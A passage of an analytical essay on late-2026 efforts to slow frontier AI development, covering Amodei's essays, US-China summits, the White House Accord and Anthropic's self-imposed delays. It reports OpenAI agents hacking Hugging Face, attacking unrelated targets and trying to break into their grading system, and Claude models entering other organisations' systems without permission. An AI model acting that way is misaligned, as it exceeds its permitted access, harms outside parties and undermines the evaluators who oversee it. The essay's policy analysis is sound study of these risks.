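American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who would reach the same capabilities some months later. But Lifland's plan is risky too, because an immediate American pause would use up much of the lead before anyone knew whether Beijing would respond. China's official warnings about an intelligence explosion haven't included an offer to slow down. Washington could reduce the risk by announcing a short pause with a fixed end and extending it only if China joined. Rendall and colleagues recommend working on safety both alone and with other countries, which seems sensible because the two efforts overlap. An American company that has learned to work with outside evaluators will find it easier to admit foreign inspectors.

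### A pact between countries that don't trust each other

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China can make a deal on AI without trusting each other or agreeing on much beyond the wish to avoid catastrophe. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) advises them to agree on warning signs, and on which kinds of work to slow or pause when the signs appear, rather than negotiate over how fast AI should advance. The signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of chips.

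Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be likely enough to be discovered, and expensive enough, that it doesn't pay. Suppose a cheater would gain G if it got away with it and lose P if it was caught, and that inspectors would catch it with probability p. Cheating doesn't pay if

pP > (1 − p)G.

Inspectors don't need to find every chip for an agreement to hold. If they caught 80 percent of attempts to cheat, a penalty larger than a quarter of the gain from cheating would be enough to deter it. If they caught 50 percent, the penalty would have to be larger than the gain.

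This works well against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body whose risk group Wagman chaired, reviews countries' controls and publishes lists of those that fall short, which can make banks wary of dealing with them. A listed country has time to reform, and other countries can still punish it. But a country that built superintelligence could become too powerful to punish, so inspectors would have to discover its cheating early enough to stop it. And if the system escaped its builder's control, punishing the builder would not help.

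The warning signs also have to be measurable. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing was so uncertain that, if the United States and China had agreed to slow down once the pace of progress doubled, they could have argued for months about whether Anthropic had reached that threshold. And METR had far better access to Anthropic than any American inspector has to a Chinese lab. To allow for errors that large, both governments would have to agree on a low threshold and slow down before the danger was obvious.

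## What happened when AI companies asked to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies called for slower progress, although no government had set a threshold or asked them to hold back. The events that followed provide a rough test of the explanations for the race.

If fear of catastrophe drives the people in charge, we would expect them to have held back even when it put them at a disadvantage, for example by delaying the training of their next models. If rivalry between states matters most, Washington and Beijing should have refused any limit that might help the other side, whatever the companies wanted. If commercial competition matters most, the companies should have talked about slowing down and asked for rules that bind everyone, while continuing to release products and raise money.

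The test is rough because these predictions overlap. A chief executive who is terrified of superintelligence but expects rivals to keep building it may behave just like one who only wants good publicity. Actions that require a company to sacrifice something are therefore better evidence than speeches, especially when the company acts alone.

### Why the call came in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 because, he said, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He attributed the faster progress mainly to AI helping to build the next generation of AI.

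The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the agents' behavior alarmed Amodei. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That timeline is a guess. If Amodei is right about the agents, the harm was small only because they weren't very capable, and more capable agents would do more harm even if nothing else changed.

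Amodei also wanted every company to act as if the incident had happened to it. By the end of September, Anthropic itself had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same week the essay came out. His resignation put an insider's dire warning in the news just before the executives agreed with one another. It is unclear how much it influenced them, and Amodei didn't give it as a reason.

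Campaigners asked for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone in a serious way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave, and Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This explains how someone could sincerely race for years and then want to slow down, though the argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which spent those years catching up with OpenAI.

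### The plan and the first replies

The plan's three steps were placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. They would check both a company's training process and its finished models, and report incidents. The evaluators wouldn't slow development themselves, but without them no company could be sure that its rivals were keeping a promise to slow down.

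Antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing on how fast to improve their products, so Amodei wanted the government's help with the second step.

For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements with China, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country with a deterrent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a few months of hidden self-improvement might change the balance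 of power, which a few hidden missiles would hardly have done.

Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all backed the call within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed the prospect of federal safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. He also wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported.

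That is a remarkable statement from a founder of OpenAI, which was set up to beat Google. Taken literally, it commits OpenAI to slowing down whenever going faster would be reckless, even if Anthropic doesn't slow down, though it leaves Altman to decide what counts as reckless.

Trump played down the need for slower progress, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Parekh writes that Washington later called the idea a hoax.

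Chinese state media dismissed the call to slow down as an attempt to protect the market leaders, though Xi soon spoke in favour of keeping AI under human control. Chinese officials had reason to distrust the plan, which could look to them like a request to stay behind. Amodei had warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", and he wanted to keep export controls in place during any talks.

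### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi had already discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* shortly before Xi came to Washington. On September 23, the day before the leaders met, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks. Altman, Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg then attended Xi's state dinner at the White House, so both presidents must have known that the industry was worried.

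The two governments announced they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November.

Other accounts describe a smaller result. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments", and *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes only a plan to discuss how the countries might notify each other of incidents. The accounts are all consistent if the governments had agreed to have a channel but had not yet decided how it would work.

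Even a basic channel for reporting accidents could be useful, though it wouldn't make anyone build AI more slowly. If American AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone in Washington could quickly explain what had happened. OpenAI asked governments for secure channels of this kind the same week as the summit.

Trump showed no interest in such limits. He said he intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Prosecutors can deter some misconduct, but they usually act after the harm is done, which would be too late in a catastrophe. On October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for closer cooperation despite the progress at the summit.

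Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also stressed AI's value in global competition. She thought this made it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

### The White House Accord

Four days after the summit talks ended, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

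- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

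The accord was a real written commitment, and it adopted part of Amodei's first step. But occasional visits from an outside auditor would satisfy its third layer, while Amodei wanted evaluators with employee-level access. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's own board has to deal with it. The accord also sets no limit on how fast a company may improve its models.

The accord also created no new regulatory requirement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the text leaves room for later laws, but that the vice president made clear the same day that the administration would rather work with AI companies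 than regulate them. Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. His anger could matter to firms that need government approval for their releases. But Trump had spent the month telling the same firms to win, so he seemed unlikely to punish one for going too fast.

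### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed what the term meant. That is a large omission, since his government now uses it for all AI.

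At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump's two positions are compatible if the guardrails are few, weak and only between the two countries. Xi sounded more cautious, and *Qiushi* had published its warning about an intelligence explosion three days earlier, but Xi didn't offer to slow Chinese developers down.

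The most specific result came out a day later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

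A rule like this could reduce the risk that two automated command systems start a war between their countries, but compliance would be hard to verify. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is technically involved, and no foreign inspector could easily tell how much thought the officer gave it. The rule also doesn't cover civilian laboratories, where superintelligence will probably be built if anyone builds it.

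Bessent insisted that competition had nothing to do with the military understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His government had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the summit.

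| | Form | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington summit, September | Announcement by both governments | Incident channel, more talks | No binding AI agreement |
| White House Accord, September 29 | Document signed by Trump and six companies | Controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| Shenzhen guardrails, November 19 | Agreement between the presidents | "Minimum guardrails" still to establish | No limit on development |
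| Military AI, November | Bessent's account of the talks | Human involvement in military decisions | Depends on each country's word |

Every item in the table is something a government or company can do while racing at full speed.

### What slowed down

The clearest change came from Anthropic. On November 30, Amodei published a second essay listing several steps the company was taking on its own. He presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

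- **Training.** Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. No particular incident caused the delay.
- **Research.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it immediately.
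- **Releases.** The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Customers keep the models they already have.
- **Staff.** More than 100 technical employees are moving from the teams that make models more capable to work such as alignment and security. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, names the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models.

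These steps make it harder for Anthropic to compete. Amodei notes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. Staff who work on security aren't improving the next Claude's coding ability, and a model kept inside the company earns no revenue from customers. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in February, but nine months later it took these steps without waiting for its rivals.

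The steps will do much less to delay dangerous AI. Postponing pretraining delays it by only two or three days, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland is more positive about the 14-day rule. He expects it to delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout an intelligence explosion. He also sees some value in practising.

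The effect of the wait depends heavily on its length. If a company finished a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capability research for about 16 percent of its time as the company's best. A 60-day wait would do so for two thirds of that time, and with a 90-day wait researchers would always be working with the previous generation. Amodei wants the law to start at 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic won't wait that long on its own.

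The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this offer almost not worth commenting on. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a system that nobody can stop, and all progress halts during each wait, the rule would delay that system by 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with older models. Häggström thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

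People who want each company to stop even if the others continue call their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued against it in November. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised his argument.

Häggström's principle is hard to reject if Anthropic's stopping would really delay the catastrophe. Amodei would deny that it would, on the grounds that OpenAI and Google would continue and Anthropic would lose its influence over them. But this doesn't explain why the wait is 14 days. If Anthropic can manage a two-week wait, it can probably manage three, and Amodei hasn't shown that two is its limit.

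The timing also makes the steps look less costly. Amodei announced them 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to hurt the offering. The share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have liked the caution, or decided that six weeks didn't matter.

OpenAI's record is less clear. ABC News reported that Altman had scaled back the company's AI development in September, and OpenAI gave safety as a reason for postponing its share offering. Yet on September 29, the day of the accord, it launched products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. It was also trying to raise at least $30 billion. That afternoon, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

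Evaluator access has advanced further than any other part of the September plan. Amodei reported in November that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. But there is little sign yet that AI progress has slowed. By early November, METR had published an estimate that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, though part of that acceleration probably happened before the call to slow down.

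### The law Amodei wants

In his second essay, Amodei puts most of his hope in legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, not only before selling it. This change matters because a model that does AI research inside a company could be dangerous even if it were never sold. After mandatory outside tests, the government could block a model's internal use as well as its release. The law would also require embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait, and would stop a company from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless its safety had kept up. States could still pass stricter laws.

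Lifland supports most of this, but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than have regulators judge whether safety has kept up with capability. Nobody yet knows how to measure safety well enough to settle that question. Inspectors can at least count chips, although they would have to work out which ones were being used for research. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block a dangerous model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

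Whether Congress would pass such a law depends partly on voters. ABC News reported that public concern about catastrophic risks from AI was growing even before the Washington summit. But people can worry about AI and also want America to win, so only a poll question that makes them choose between more safety and a bigger lead over China would show which matters more to them.

### Scoring the predictions

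Fear of catastrophe predicted Anthropic's behavior moderately well and other companies' behavior poorly. Anthropic made real sacrifices without waiting for its competitors, which is hard to explain if its warnings were only marketing. But it chose sacrifices it could easily survive, and made the longer wait depend on a law that Congress may never pass. Fear seems to have changed how Anthropic competes without making the company willing to lose the race.

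Officials mostly refused, as the rivalry view predicted. Trump rejected limits and gave winning as his reason, and the American and Chinese governments cooperated only where it didn't affect who was ahead. But Trump also disliked domestic regulation because he thought it would hurt innovation, so he might have refused even without a Chinese competitor. Rivalry explains Xi's conduct less well. He spoke up for safety while Trump resisted, although the country that is behind should be more reluctant to accept limits. Xi gave up nothing by doing so, since he offered no limits on Chinese developers, and his remarks may have been aimed at American export controls.

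The commercial prediction fits OpenAI best. Its leaders agreed with the call to slow down, then launched products and looked for money. The prediction does not fit Anthropic's pause in releases, which a company interested only in revenue would have avoided. But competition between American companies probably explains why the pause was so limited. Amodei himself compared the loss of six weeks with the few months that separate American laboratories, a much smaller gap than the six to twelve months he gives for China.

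January will provide better evidence. Anthropic could extend the delay if its alignment and security still aren't good enough, even while OpenAI and Google train their next models. That would be a far greater sacrifice than anything it did in 2026. OpenAI or Google could also adopt a waiting period. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could turn the "minimum guardrails" into a limit on development.
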